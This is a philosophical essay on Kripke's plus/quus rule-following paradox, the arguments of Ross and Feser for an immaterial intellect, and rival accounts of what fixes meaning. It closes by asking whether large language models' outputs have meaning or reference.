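This last reason is the most ambitious, but it doesn't quite prove the premise. A sceptic who is right about meaning cannot state his view in words with determinate meanings, but he can still start from his opponents' belief in meaning and show that it leads to problems that they have to solve. And something can be the case even if nobody can say so. For example, before there were languages, nobody could say that there were none.

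The philosopher Peter Dillard objected that the validity of an argument in a formal language does not depend on facts about human thinking. In *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017), Feser replies that the question is whether anyone's thinking follows the valid rule. Under a quus-like version of modus ponens, we would infer q if the premises contain fewer than a billion words, and the opposite of q otherwise. Everybody's reasoning so far fits this rule, though it is invalid. So Feser is right that we need to explain why people are following modus ponens instead. But Ross was wrong to suggest that reasoning would be unreliable if they weren't. If the sentences have their usual meanings, an inference with short premises will never lead from truth to falsehood, whichever rule the reasoner is following.

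Dillard also suggested, based on an idea of W. V. Quine's, that a person counts as adding as long as her answers don't strike other people as bizarre. Feser gives counterexamples from teaching logic. Beginners find this valid argument bizarre: either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore, the sky is blue. Many of them will also accept the invalid argument that it must be raining because the streets are wet and rain makes streets wet. And a sceptic can ask what a puzzled look means, just as he can ask what "plus" means.

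Most materialists would rather keep the first premise, since they believe that people add. Adding in the ordinary sense requires only that 125 be the right answer to the question the person is asking herself, and that 5 be a mistake. Ross also required the whole function to be "wholly present" in a single act of thinking. Our certainty that we can add supports the ordinary claim but not Ross's. Richard Wein makes a similar objection in a guest post on Robert Oerter's blog, archived with Oerter's *Physics Lies!* (2013). Wein denies that people think in "pure forms" but sees no reason to conclude that they don't really square numbers.

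Ross therefore faces a dilemma. If "determinate" has his demanding sense, a materialist can reject the first premise and still say that people add. If the word has its ordinary sense, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second premise becomes the claim that no physical process can have a standard of correctness.

### Hilda and the calculator

Oerter, a physicist, accused Ross of a double standard. Ross wrote that even a person's mistakes can show that she can add, but he treated a wrong answer that a machine might give in the distant future as evidence that it had never added. Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add. Other people can observe only her physical actions and responses, which are as consistent with quus as a calculator's are. Oerter argued that if Ross's reasoning shows that the calculator doesn't add, it also shows that Hilda doesn't.

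In *Can machines beg the question?* (2013), Feser answers by spelling out the rest of the argument:

- Machines are purely physical, and no formal thinking is a physical process, so machines don't do formal thinking.
- People do formal thinking, and no formal thinking is a physical process, so people are not purely physical.

Oerter can conclude that Hilda doesn't add only by assuming that she is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. He accepted this on 5 November 2013, apologised for his tone, and gave up the example.

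He was right that Ross is not inconsistent. But the argument assumes that people do formal thinking and that machines are purely physical. If a machine did formal thinking, the same reasoning would show that the machine was not purely physical. Feser says that both sides agree about machines, but Oerter agrees because he thinks that everything is physical. Someone who believes that thinking involves something non-physical needs a separate reason to say that machines lack it, and the quus paradox doesn't provide one.

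Dillard raised the related difficulty of how we know what anyone else is thinking if thoughts are immaterial and we observe only other people's bodies. Feser replies that everybody faces this problem, including materialists. This is a fair defence of Ross, but it doesn't help to separate Hilda from the calculator. We could reasonably believe that Hilda has a mind because she is built like us and the calculator isn't, but that is an argument from resemblance and doesn't depend on quus.

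### What do the physical facts leave open?

Oerter kept another objection, that Ross showed only that we can't *know* which function a machine computes. The finite list of answers a machine has given fits many functions, but in a deterministic world, a complete physical description would settle what the machine would do with any input, including when a wire would burn out and what answer it would then give.

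Dillard made a similar point with an invented process called "schmitosis". It matches mitosis, in which a cell's nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes, except that after some enormous number of divisions the chromosomes come out different. Every division so far fits both descriptions, but nobody would conclude from this that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that mitosis is immaterial.

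These objections succeed against much of what Ross wrote. He relied heavily on the idea that two functions might first differ after a machine's lifetime, but a full physical description covers what the machine *would* do as well as what it does. The objections don't refute Kripke's point about malfunctions, though, since we can predict an answer from a physical description without knowing whether it will be a mistake. Oerter says that a computer with a burnt-out wire would be executing something like quaddition. If he applied this generally, he would face the error problem again, because no calculator could ever make a mistake.

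Feser replies to Dillard that mitosis has no meaning, so it is not a proper parallel to addition. This is a good answer, but it narrows the second premise. Ross thought that even a falling body was indeterminate between rival laws, but Feser is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a cell can be undergoing mitosis and not schmitosis. He still needs to show that no physical process has a determinate *meaning*, or standard of correctness. To do so, he would have to refute every physical account of where such a standard might come from, including Lewis's natural functions and Millikan's purposes.

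He does borrow an example from Hilary Putnam that bears on purposes. Suppose that dogs evolved a brain state that helps them get meat. A vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat will satisfy and nourish a dog just as well. Putnam argued that nothing in the dog's evolution makes the state about meat in particular, rather than about anything edible with that smell and taste. This is good evidence that selection leaves some contents open, but it doesn't show that selection leaves all of them open. A history that doesn't separate meat from a perfect substitute might still favour plus over quus if, as Lewis thought, plus is the more natural function.

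Feser also considers a suggestion by Brian Leftow that facts about the brain and its surroundings might together fix what a person is thinking. He replies that we can treat the person and her surroundings as a single large machine and ask whether that machine is adding or malfunctioning. This reply works against anyone who only adds more physical facts of the same kind. But if the surroundings include a history of selection, that history may provide a standard for what counts as a malfunction, and making the machine larger doesn't show that this standard is wrong.

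### Would an immaterial mind be better off?

Even if no physical fact rules out quus, it doesn't follow that an immaterial one would. Kripke's sceptic let the speaker cite anything in her mind, physical or not, including a special state of meaning addition that nothing else explains. Kripke called the appeal to such a state "desperate". He objected that it would have to be a finite object in a finite mind, and he asked how any finite state could be immune to a quus-like interpretation. This question applies to souls as much as to brains, because a soul that has had finitely many thoughts about addition is in the same position as a speaker who has done finitely many sums.

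Ross believed that the mind is not finite in the relevant way. He argued that even if a brain could realise 10¹⁴⁰ different thoughts, one for each of its states, there would be infinitely many mathematical theorems it could not understand, whereas a person can in principle understand any theorem. But people have only ever understood finitely many theorems, and that record is just as good evidence that human understanding has a limit. Ross needed some other reason to believe that it has none.

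Feser's better reply draws on the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, to which he and Ross belong. In that tradition, sensations and mental images are bodily, and only the intellect, which grasps concepts, is immaterial. A mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides looks much like a picture of a circle, but someone thinking about the figure knows which of the two she has in mind. So Feser can accept everything Kripke said about images and headaches.

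Feser argues that Kripke imagined the special state of meaning addition as a sign that still needs a meaning. Smoke can be a sign of fire, but it also has a chemistry of its own, and it might have signified nothing. A concept, on Feser's view, has no nature apart from what it is about. Medieval and later scholastic philosophers called such things formal signs. Feser takes an argument for their existence from Francis Parker and Henry Veatch's *Logic as a Human Instrument* (1959). It starts from the regress of interpretations and concludes that the regress can end only if some signs simply are their meanings. The sceptic can't reinterpret such signs.

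Feser is right that calling this view mysterious does not refute it. The argument from the endless regress also gives good reason to think that something has meaning without needing an interpretation, but not that this thing is immaterial. A materialist who accepts that meaning addition is an unexplained state can say that it is a state of a living human body. Feser himself holds that dogs, trees and even water are wholly material, yet have powers that their parts don't explain. He would answer that anything physical has a nature apart from its meaning. This is plainly true of ink and smoke, but he and the materialist disagree about whether it is true of every state of a person.

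So an immaterial state excludes quus because of its unexplained meaning, not because it is immaterial. If we ask why the state is about plus, Feser can only answer that it is about plus by its nature. Someone could give the same answer about a physical state in a person or a machine.

### Feser on current AI

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), Feser replied that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Computers only simulate this, he argued, because their programs respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. He thinks this is true of machine learning as well as older programs. He compared AI to stage magic.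 However good a conjuror's tricks become, we know they aren't real magic, because we know what kind of methods the conjuror uses.

Feser does not use quus in this reply, though he lists an earlier post on Kripke as further reading. Without Ross's argument, the reply faces the parity problem, because a nerve cell also responds only to the physical properties of the signals that reach it, not to their meanings. Feser can say that people also have an immaterial intellect, but then his case against AI depends on his case for that intellect. The comparison with magic has the same weakness. We can rule out magic by looking at the conjuror's methods because we agree that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether a physical process can be thinking.

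### Arguments that don't rely on Ross

Boghossian reached a related conclusion in his 2015 paper on whether meaning is a natural phenomenon. He argued that if meaning is determinate, it does not even supervene on non-semantic facts, which we can state without mentioning meaning or content. Meaning would supervene on these facts if any two speakers who were alike in all of them had to mean the same thing. If Boghossian is right, one such speaker could mean plus and the other quus. His reasons include the objections to dispositions and naturalness described earlier.

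This argument doesn't favour souls, because any features of a soul that we can describe without mentioning meaning would also be non-semantic facts, and would leave the choice between plus and quus just as open. The argument is also only as strong as the case against each proposed basis for meaning. Someone who thinks that algebraic laws make addition objectively simpler, for example, can reject it. Its conclusion is also hard to accept, because it implies that two speakers could mean different things without anything else about them explaining why.

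Anandi Hattiangadi's "Quadders and Zombies" (2024) adapts David Chalmers's well-known zombie argument about consciousness. A philosopher's zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Chalmers argued that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, so the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone is conscious. Hattiangadi's quadder is physically identical to an ordinary speaker but means quaddition by "plus". If quadders are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone means addition. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical or fixed by what is physical, would then be false.

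We may not be able to conceive of a quadder. She has the same brain as an ordinary speaker, so she says 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Since she means quus, she is wrong about this and nearly every other large sum, and she never notices. It is easier to imagine a quadder whose cut-off is higher than any number she could deal with, because she would make no more mistakes than anybody else. But then it is harder to say what we are imagining when we suppose that she differs from someone who means plus.

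Even if quadders are conceivable, they may not be possible. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but water is H₂O, so there could not be water without hydrogen. A physicalist can say that meaning addition by "plus" is likewise some physical state, though nobody knows which. Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi can reply, as Guardo does to dispositionalists, that this identity would itself need explaining.

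Neither argument separates people from machines. If meaning depends on something beyond the physical facts, machines might have it too. Chalmers, for instance, thinks that consciousness is not physical but that a machine organised the same way as a brain would be conscious. Someone could hold a similar view about meaning.

### The possible positions

One can hold that neither people nor machines have determinate concepts. This view treats people and machines alike, and it doesn't require souls or unexplained meanings. But it implies that no answer to a sum is ever a mistake by the speaker's own standard. Anyone who holds it also has to explain what they are doing when they argue for it. And it doesn't support the complaint that a calculator or a language model is *merely* a machine, since people would lack determinate concepts for the same reason.

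One can hold instead that both people and machines can have determinate concepts, but then one has to say what fixes the standard of correctness. If natural functions together with a history of selection or training fix it, it will sometimes be unclear which of two functions a machine or a person has as its standard. If a basic fact that nothing else explains fixes it, we need some way to tell which things that fact is true of. This position doesn't imply that any existing machine has the concept of addition.

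The remaining position is that only people have determinate concepts. It is the most popular position among those who use quus against machines, and the hardest to defend. Its defenders need a feature that rules out quus and that people have but machines lack. Ross and Feser propose an immaterial intellect. But they rule out quus only by saying that this intellect's thoughts are determinate by nature, and they have no argument from quus that a machine could not have such thoughts.

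## Can a shared practice supply the standard of correctness?

When the speaker learned to add, other people marked her sums, and they would still object if she answered 5 to 68 + 57. So the standard she has to meet may come from her dealings with other people rather than from her mind or brain. Kripke ended his book with a proposal along these lines, which he attributed to Wittgenstein. The proposal accepts the sceptic's argument that no fact constitutes what she means, so Kripke did not offer the community as such a fact.

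### Kripke's sceptical solution

A straight solution to the puzzle identifies a fact that meaning consists in. A sceptical solution concedes that there is no such fact and explains our talk of meaning in another way. Kripke modelled his sceptical solution on Hume's, which conceded that we never find anything in one event that makes another follow, and explained our talk of causes by our habits of expectation.

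As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the proposal replaces the question of what would make the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true with the questions of when people may assert it and what use it is to them. Kripke held that we may assert it if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy sums, and his wrong answers are not often bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, but answering 115 would not, because Jones would seem to have used our procedure and forgotten to carry.

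To show the use of such talk, Kripke imagined handing a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple with each. As long as exchanges go like this, the customer and the grocer can each say that the other means five by "five". If the grocer started charging 5p for two items priced at 68p and 57p, his customers would no longer be entitled to say that he means addition by "plus".

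Smith, who never carries, is less of a problem here than he was for dispositional theories. We can still say that he means addition, because his procedure is so like ours and we know how to correct it. His own dispositions don't have to make his answer of 28 a mistake, since other people compare it with the answer they would give. Kripke treated the agreement among these people as a brute fact. Explaining it by saying they have all grasped addition would bring back the kind of fact that the sceptic had ruled out.

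A person considered in isolation has no standard of this kind. If Robinson Crusoe had been alone since birth, he could judge his answers only by whether they seemed right to him. Kripke concluded that nobody can follow a rule privately, but he allowed that we can say a castaway adds. When we say this, we compare his answers with ours and treat him as one of us. This comparison doesn't depend on what Jones or Crusoe is made of, so it doesn't exclude machines in advance.

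### A community is finite too

Blackburn objected that a community is no better placed than Crusoe, because the finitude problem applies to it too. Even if its members agree on every sum that anyone will ever attempt, they could all be quadding, with a cut-off too high for any of them to reach. And if there is no difference between what seems right to Crusoe and what is right for him, the same is true of the community.

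This is a strong objection to the view that agreement constitutes meaning. Horwich, for example, holds that a person means by a word whatever it means in her community, and he explains the community's meaning by its members' dispositions. The difficulty of matching a single speaker's dispositions with plus rather than quus then also arises for the group. The objection has less force against Kripke's proposal, because he already concedes that no fact makes the community a community of adders. He claims only that people are entitled to call one another adders.

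Blackburn's stronger objection to that proposal is that Crusoe can compare today's answer with what he wrote down last week, and correct one of them. If other people's corrections can make it possible for him to be mistaken, it is hard to see why his own later corrections cannot. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker likewise argued that a practice requires many occasions but not many people. A community does have an advantage, since others can catch a mistake that someone repeats every time he checks his own work, but this does not show that a solitary person cannot correct himself.

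### Is the sceptical solution coherent?

Boghossian and Hattiangadi have both raised a more serious objection, that nobody can state the sceptical solution without relying on the facts it denies. If no fact makes "Jones means addition" true, there seem to be two ways to understand the sentence.

One is an error theory, on which the sentence is false but useful. J. L. Mackie thought, similarly, that moral judgements are all false but that accepting some of them helps people to cooperate. In the same way, it might be useful to say that Jones means addition, provided that people say it only when his answers agree with theirs. But that proviso is a norm, and something has to determine what it requires in new cases. The sceptic can suggest that it requires agreement until next Tuesday and disagreement afterwards. An error theorist about rules has denied that there are any facts about whether people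 comply with a norm, and so can't answer the sceptic.

The alternative is non-factualism, the view that the sentence has some job other than stating a fact. But sentences with other jobs also have conditions of correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" We would naturally say that his words are correct if he plans to write a fugue. But his past uses fit another condition equally well. Under that condition, until some future date the words are correct if he plans to write a fugue, and after that date they are correct if he plans to write a novel. To explain why the first condition governs Glenn's words, the non-factualist needs the kind of fact that non-factualism denies.

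Allan Gibbard, who explains claims about meaning by the plans they express, faces the same charge, because something has to settle what would count as carrying out a plan. He replied to Hattiangadi with an analogy. Someone who holds that being good consists in being pleasurable identifies goodness with a natural property, but her claim is still an ethical one. Meaning might likewise consist in some natural property, although saying so would express a plan. Gibbard could therefore accept an explanation of meaning and still hold that claims about meaning express plans. But the analogy does not supply that explanation, and the sceptic has already argued that the obvious candidates do not rule out quus.

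Kripke's proposal was supposed to show that people are *entitled* to say that Jones means addition, not just that they do say it, which the sceptic never denied. A defender could say that the proposal only describes when people say this and when they stop, without laying down a norm. That would be coherent, but as Warren Goldfarb objected, conditions that only describe what people do are not normative, so they don't show that people are entitled to say it.

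### Meaning facts of another kind

George Wilson thinks that Kripke's proposal does not give up facts about meaning. He distinguishes two conclusions in Kripke's text. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion, that there are no facts of the kind the sceptic asked for, but rejects the radical one, that nobody means anything. In Wilson's view, the basic conclusion rules out only classical realism, on which a speaker gives a word its meaning by first picking out a property or function and then deciding that it will determine the word's correct use. Wilson argues that nobody could pick out addition without already using language.

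He therefore accepts that there are facts about meaning but denies that they exist before people use the word. What we mean, he writes, "gets settled only over the course of time". On this view, 125 becomes the right answer to 68 + 57 as people go on adding and judging one another's sums, and nothing the speaker did last year had made it right.

Michael Kremer objects that this leads to subjectivism. If people had settled on 5 instead, it seems 5 would have been right. The view also seems to leave no standard for sums nobody will ever calculate. Miller argues that the sceptic's original challenge applies to Wilson's facts, which were supposed to avoid it.

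Scholars still disagree about whether Wilson has read Kripke correctly. Miller, in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, reads the sceptical solution as a form of quasi-realism, an attempt to justify talking as though there were facts about meaning without assuming any at the start. Boyd, in *Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein*, criticises Miller's argument against Wilson but offers a new one against him. Šumonja, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, defends a reading on which there are facts about meaning simply because we ordinarily say there are. Such facts would be of little use against the sceptic, who wants to know what makes those ordinary statements true.

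### Refusing to reduce meaning

Non-reductionists accept that there are facts about meaning but deny that anyone can explain them in terms that leave meaning out. Part of Kripke's complaint about this view was that it is mysterious how a finite state could cover endlessly many sums. Crispin Wright finds nothing mysterious in this. If a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land, her intention covers any number of possible trespassers she has never thought of, and an intention to add could cover any number of sums in the same way. This is a fair reply to that complaint, but the sceptic can still ask what makes her intention concern trespassers and not some quus-like class of people.

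John McDowell thinks we should not try to answer the sceptic. The sceptic assumes that whatever is in a speaker's mind needs an interpretation before it can separate right answers from wrong ones. That assumption leads either to a regress of interpretations or to a special interpretation that needs no other, which McDowell regards as a myth. He concludes that understanding doesn't have to involve interpretation. A walker who comes to a signpost goes the way it points because other people trained her to. She is following the signpost and not merely reacting to it, because her training brought her into a custom of using signposts. Likewise, someone who grew up with the custom of adding understands, without interpreting, that 68 + 57 calls for 125.

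Barry Stroud also traces the paradox to a mistaken demand. The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognise without understanding any language, and rules for what it would be correct to say given those facts. But a person who understood no language could not understand the rules.

McDowell and Stroud explain well why the search for a final interpretation fails. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, even someone who doesn't assume that understanding is interpretation can ask what makes it possible for answers to be correct or incorrect. A custom of adding could also have the same history as a custom of quadding with a high cut-off. McDowell can say that ours is a custom of adding and that nobody can explain this from outside the custom, but then he doesn't answer the sceptic's question.

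This reply also makes it hard to explain how children join the custom. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* describes the problem for non-reductionists. A child starts with no concepts and ends up with some, and any detailed account of the change threatens to reduce her concepts to whatever she had before.

Wright thinks non-reductionists should say more, in particular about how people know what they mean without studying their own behaviour. He proposes that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, and that meaning works in a similar way. If she judges in good conditions that she means addition, normally she does. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, doubts that this could be true of mental content in general, because the judgement has a content of its own, which something other than a judgement has to give it. Boghossian doesn't consider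 this objection decisive. But Wright takes the notion of judgement as primitive, so his proposal can exclude quus only if the judgement is already about addition.

### The inference problem

Boghossian also raises a problem that would remain even if the sceptic conceded that people have intentions with definite contents. Suppose someone adopts the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as she receives it. She follows this rule, rather than merely acting in a way that fits it, only if it is her reason for replying.

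When an email arrives, it seems that she must combine her general intention with the thought that this is an email she has just received, and conclude that she should answer it now. That is an inference. To draw it, she has to follow another rule, which allows her to go from "If C, do A" and "C" to "Do A". If following this rule also means having an intention and inferring what it requires, she needs a further inference, and so on without end. The same would be true of someone who intends to answer "plus" questions with the sum and has just heard one. In outline, these five claims cannot all be true:

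1. It is possible to follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have a mental state with general content, such as an intention.
4. To act on such a state, one has to infer what it requires in the circumstances.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

The third claim looks like the best one to give up, but accepting a rule would then have to be a disposition, and Boghossian argues that it can't be. Someone's acceptance of modus ponens explains why she is disposed to reason by it, and nothing can explain itself. Supposing that the inference is unconscious doesn't help, because the regress would start again there. Nor can he comfortably give up the first claim, since he has been relying on deductive inference throughout. The remaining option is to give up the fourth and treat applying a rule as something basic that involves no inference, though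 he isn't sure that this makes sense.

Boghossian allows that a calculator is adding if the rule programmed into it explains its answers, even if the rule isn't its reason for giving them. So we don't have to explain how a calculator could act for reasons, but the finitude and error problems remain.

Wright found a similar difficulty in the simplest uses of words. If someone applied the word "red" by following a rule, she would first have to recognise that the circumstances called for it. To do that, she would already need the concept that learning the word was supposed to give her. He concluded that in such cases nothing really guides us.

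Miller's *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024) in effect takes up the option that Boghossian left open. Miller argues that a person who accepts a rule can apply it without further inference if she has been trained in a practice of following rules of that sort. This is how Miller understands Wittgenstein's remark about obeying a rule "blindly". On Miller's account, Jones means addition by "plus" if he intends to use his ability with the word in accordance with the standard for addition. It is a basic fact about Jones that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. It also matters that Jones is human, because people respond to training so similarly that it almost always succeeds.

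Boghossian (2025), reviewing *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning*, starts from the model of rule-following in his earlier paper. On this model, a person who follows a rule accepts it, acts correctly if she does what it says, and acts as she does because she accepts it, with the rule as her reason. The last condition is the hardest for Miller. If no inference leads from the rule to the answer 125, he has to explain how the rule can be Jones's reason for that answer and not just its cause. Miller excludes quus by saying that Jones's intention is about addition. Feser said much the same of immaterial concepts, but Miller's account requires only a human being with the right training.

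### A sense of what fits

Other philosophers look for something between a bare disposition and a full grasp of a rule. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Ginsborg describes a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. After reaching 40, she says 42. If someone asks whether she should have said 43, she can't cite the rule "add two", which she may never have heard, but she insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg calls this attitude primitive normativity. It is the sense that a response is appropriate to what came before, and it doesn't depend on having a rule in mind.

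A parrot and a child can both learn to say "green" when they see green things. Natural tendencies explain how each goes on from its training, but only the child takes her response to be appropriate. Ginsborg proposes that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum and, in each case, to take that answer to be appropriate given one's earlier uses of the word. If a speaker adding 68 and 57 forgets to carry and says 115, she is mistaken, because 125 is the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

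Like simpler dispositional views, this view excludes the original quus. For the harder cases, Ginsborg assumes that a dispositionalist can solve the finitude and error problems. Smith's case shows how much depends on this assumption. He thinks 28 is the appropriate answer to 19 + 19, even after checking, so he is right if his sense of what fits sets the standard.

Ginsborg considers a child who feels as sure that 43 comes after 40 as we are that 42 does. She replies that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and that the mere possibility of a contrary intuition doesn't undermine ours. This may entitle us to keep saying 42, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question of what makes our intuition right and the child's wrong.

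In *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Miller raises three further objections. People have forgotten most of their past uses of "plus", no two people have the same history with the word, and everybody's history contains mistakes. The second objection seems weak, because different examples can call for the same continuation, just as people can learn the word "green" from different collections of green things. The third is much stronger. Suppose a child once recited 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. It still seems that she should say 42 next, but only if we set the 15 aside as a mistake. To call it a mistake, we apparently have to rely on the rule "add two", but Ginsborg's notion of appropriateness was supposed to come before any rule.

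In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, Miller also argues that there is no motive for accepting Ginsborg's view over Stroud's or McDowell's. The case of a child learning her first concepts may provide one. If she can feel that 42 fits before she has the concept of adding two, there is a stage between having no concepts and having some, and McDowell's account of custom doesn't describe that stage. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* examines whether Ginsborg's view can help describe it.

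### Reasons and a shared world

Robert Brandom also explains meaning by norms, but he thinks people create them by holding one another to account. What a speaker means depends on what her words commit her to and what entitles her to say them. If she says there are 68 sheep in one field and 57 in the next, others will treat her as committed to there being 125 altogether. If she says there are 5, they will ask her for reasons, and she will have to give some or withdraw the claim.

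So 125 is right because of what people hold her to. Critics such as Daniel Whiting object that Brandom has to describe the practice without mentioning meaning. He is left with noises that people treat as proper or improper, and such a pattern fits more than one interpretation. Blackburn's point about agreement applies too, since the pattern also fits a practice that commits people to 5 once the numbers are too large for anybody to handle.

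Donald Davidson's "triangulation" argument relies on two people and the world they share. When a single creature reacts to a cow, the causes of its reaction include the cow, the light from the cow, and events in the creature's own eyes. Nothing about the creature alone makes its reaction a response to the cow rather than to the light or the events in its eyes. If two people react to the cow and to each other, the cow is the cause they have in common.

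Verheggen builds on this argument. She holds that having standards of correctness requires being aware that one might be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from talking with someone else about the world around them. Two people may disagree about how many sheep there are, for instance, and go and count. The argument doesn't require a community that agrees, because the two people don't have to mean the same things by their words. But it does imply that someone who had never communicated with anyone would have neither a language nor thoughts. It is not obvious why Crusoe couldn't count his goats twice, get different results, and learn that he makes mistakes.

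Counting sheep doesn't rule out a quus-like function whose cut-off is larger than any flock, and Verheggen doesn't suggest that it does. She thinks two people can settle a disagreement only if they are already committed to standards of correctness, so their exchanges can't explain those standards without presupposing them. She offers a necessary condition for meaning anything, but doesn't identify a fact that makes someone mean plus rather than quus.

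None of these accounts distinguishes plus from a quus function with a very high cut-off without assuming facts about meaning or norms. The last column of the table shows what each account takes for granted. The accounts still imply conditions that any rule-follower has to meet, most of which don't mention human beings. Whether language models meet these conditions is a separate question.

| Account | What a rule-follower needs | What the account takes for granted |
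|---|---|---|
| Kripke's sceptical solution | Answers that agree with a community's often enough, and people who can correct the others | That people's answers agree |
| McDowell | Training in a custom | That the custom is one of adding |
| Wright | Judgements about what it means or intends | That the judgements have content |
| Miller | Training in a practice, and an intention to meet its standard | That the intention concerns addition |
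| Ginsborg | A reliable disposition, and a sense that each response is appropriate | That some responses really are appropriate, and that dispositions can single out the sum |
| Brandom | Answerability to others for reasons | The norms by which people hold one another to account |
| Verheggen | Communication with someone else about a shared world, and awareness that it could be wrong | A commitment to standards of correctness |

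## Do language models take part in practices that give words meaning?

A language model learns from what people have written, and people correct it, though nobody brings it up as parents bring up a child. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers give the model text, often trillions of words, divided into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to make the right tokens more likely. The model can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. In posttraining, developers train it on examples of good replies and then on feedback about its own replies. The feedback can come from people who rank the replies or from a program that, for instance, checks a sum.

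After this training, a model will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Philosophers disagree about whether its "125" means anything, and about whether the model is answerable for a wrong answer, as a person would be.

### Do words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the model's words mean anything. Their argument has two premises:

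1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of that kind.

To support the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assume she means that. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. Her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have a more convenient interpretation. Similarly, "She was wearing her red glasses" could be about either of two women, and the speaker's intention settles which.

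The premise is also supposed to cover words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's marks with the conventions of one of them. She can't make a word mean whatever she likes, because she has to expect her audience to understand her. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that without intentions, nothing would make her marks English. The intentions needn't be conscious. A child has the right intention if her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, explains why she says "bat".

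They give several reasons for the second premise. A program divides text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, not by what they mean, so information about which units are meaningful is lost before the model receives anything. The word "bat" is also converted to the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. They also see no way for the network to detect that its vectors stand for words, since the same type of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans. Because training rewards the model for predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens go together, and any intention would be to predict the next one.

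The points about tokens are weak. Sita also hears the same sound whichever kind of "bat" a speaker means, and she works out which from the context. A model does something comparable. As Millière and Buckner explain, the vector for a token starts out the same every time, but each layer revises it using the surrounding tokens. "Bat" in a sentence about caves and "bat" in a sentence about cricket can therefore have quite different vectors by the later layers. Finding out whether any of these later states works like a concept requires studying trained models, since the form of the input doesn't settle it.

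Training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that this is all it does. Millière and Buckner call inferring that it does a "redescription fallacy". People who make this inference confuse what shaped a system with what the system does, and they overlook posttraining, which rewards other things. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it doesn't follow that people only ever intend to reproduce.

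Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, based on how models choose their words. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she can choose among many sentences, but they all express her belief about which train to take. A model picks each token partly at random, so it may give incompatible answers to the same question, and then no single belief explains them. But this is a reason to deny only that the model has a belief about that question. It doesn't apply to 68 + 57 if the model gives 125 every time.

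They could instead make the more general claim that even the later vectors are open to many interpretations. That is true, but the activity of Sita's nerve cells is open to many interpretations too. Their first premise relies on her thoughts to settle what her words mean, and Kripke's sceptic asks what settles the content of her thoughts. Hattiangadi's own argument about quadders, people physically like us who mean quaddition, suggests that the physical facts about Sita don't settle it either. So they need a further reason to think that her concepts have determinate contents and that nothing in a model does.

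### Words borrowed from a community

Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view, called externalism, to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone.

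The difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. It can't be that he knows who Peano was, because the only thing he has ever read about Peano is that same false sentence. Similarly, many people who can't tell elms from beeches still use "beech" for the tree that experts call a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong.

A model may know no more about the world than Luke knows about Peano, but its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, not just shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if the model belongs to the community that uses those words, its words refer too. They leave open whether it does. A speaker may need to intend to use words as her community does, but they point out that this intention must be very undemanding, since small children have it. They add that it would be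 unfair to expect more of models than of children.

They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with others only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he was using English words. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a speaker must have seen or touched the things she talks about. It does less to show that models belong to the community, because Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out.

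Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it helps the case for language models. They quote Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do, and they argue that models can't intend anything.

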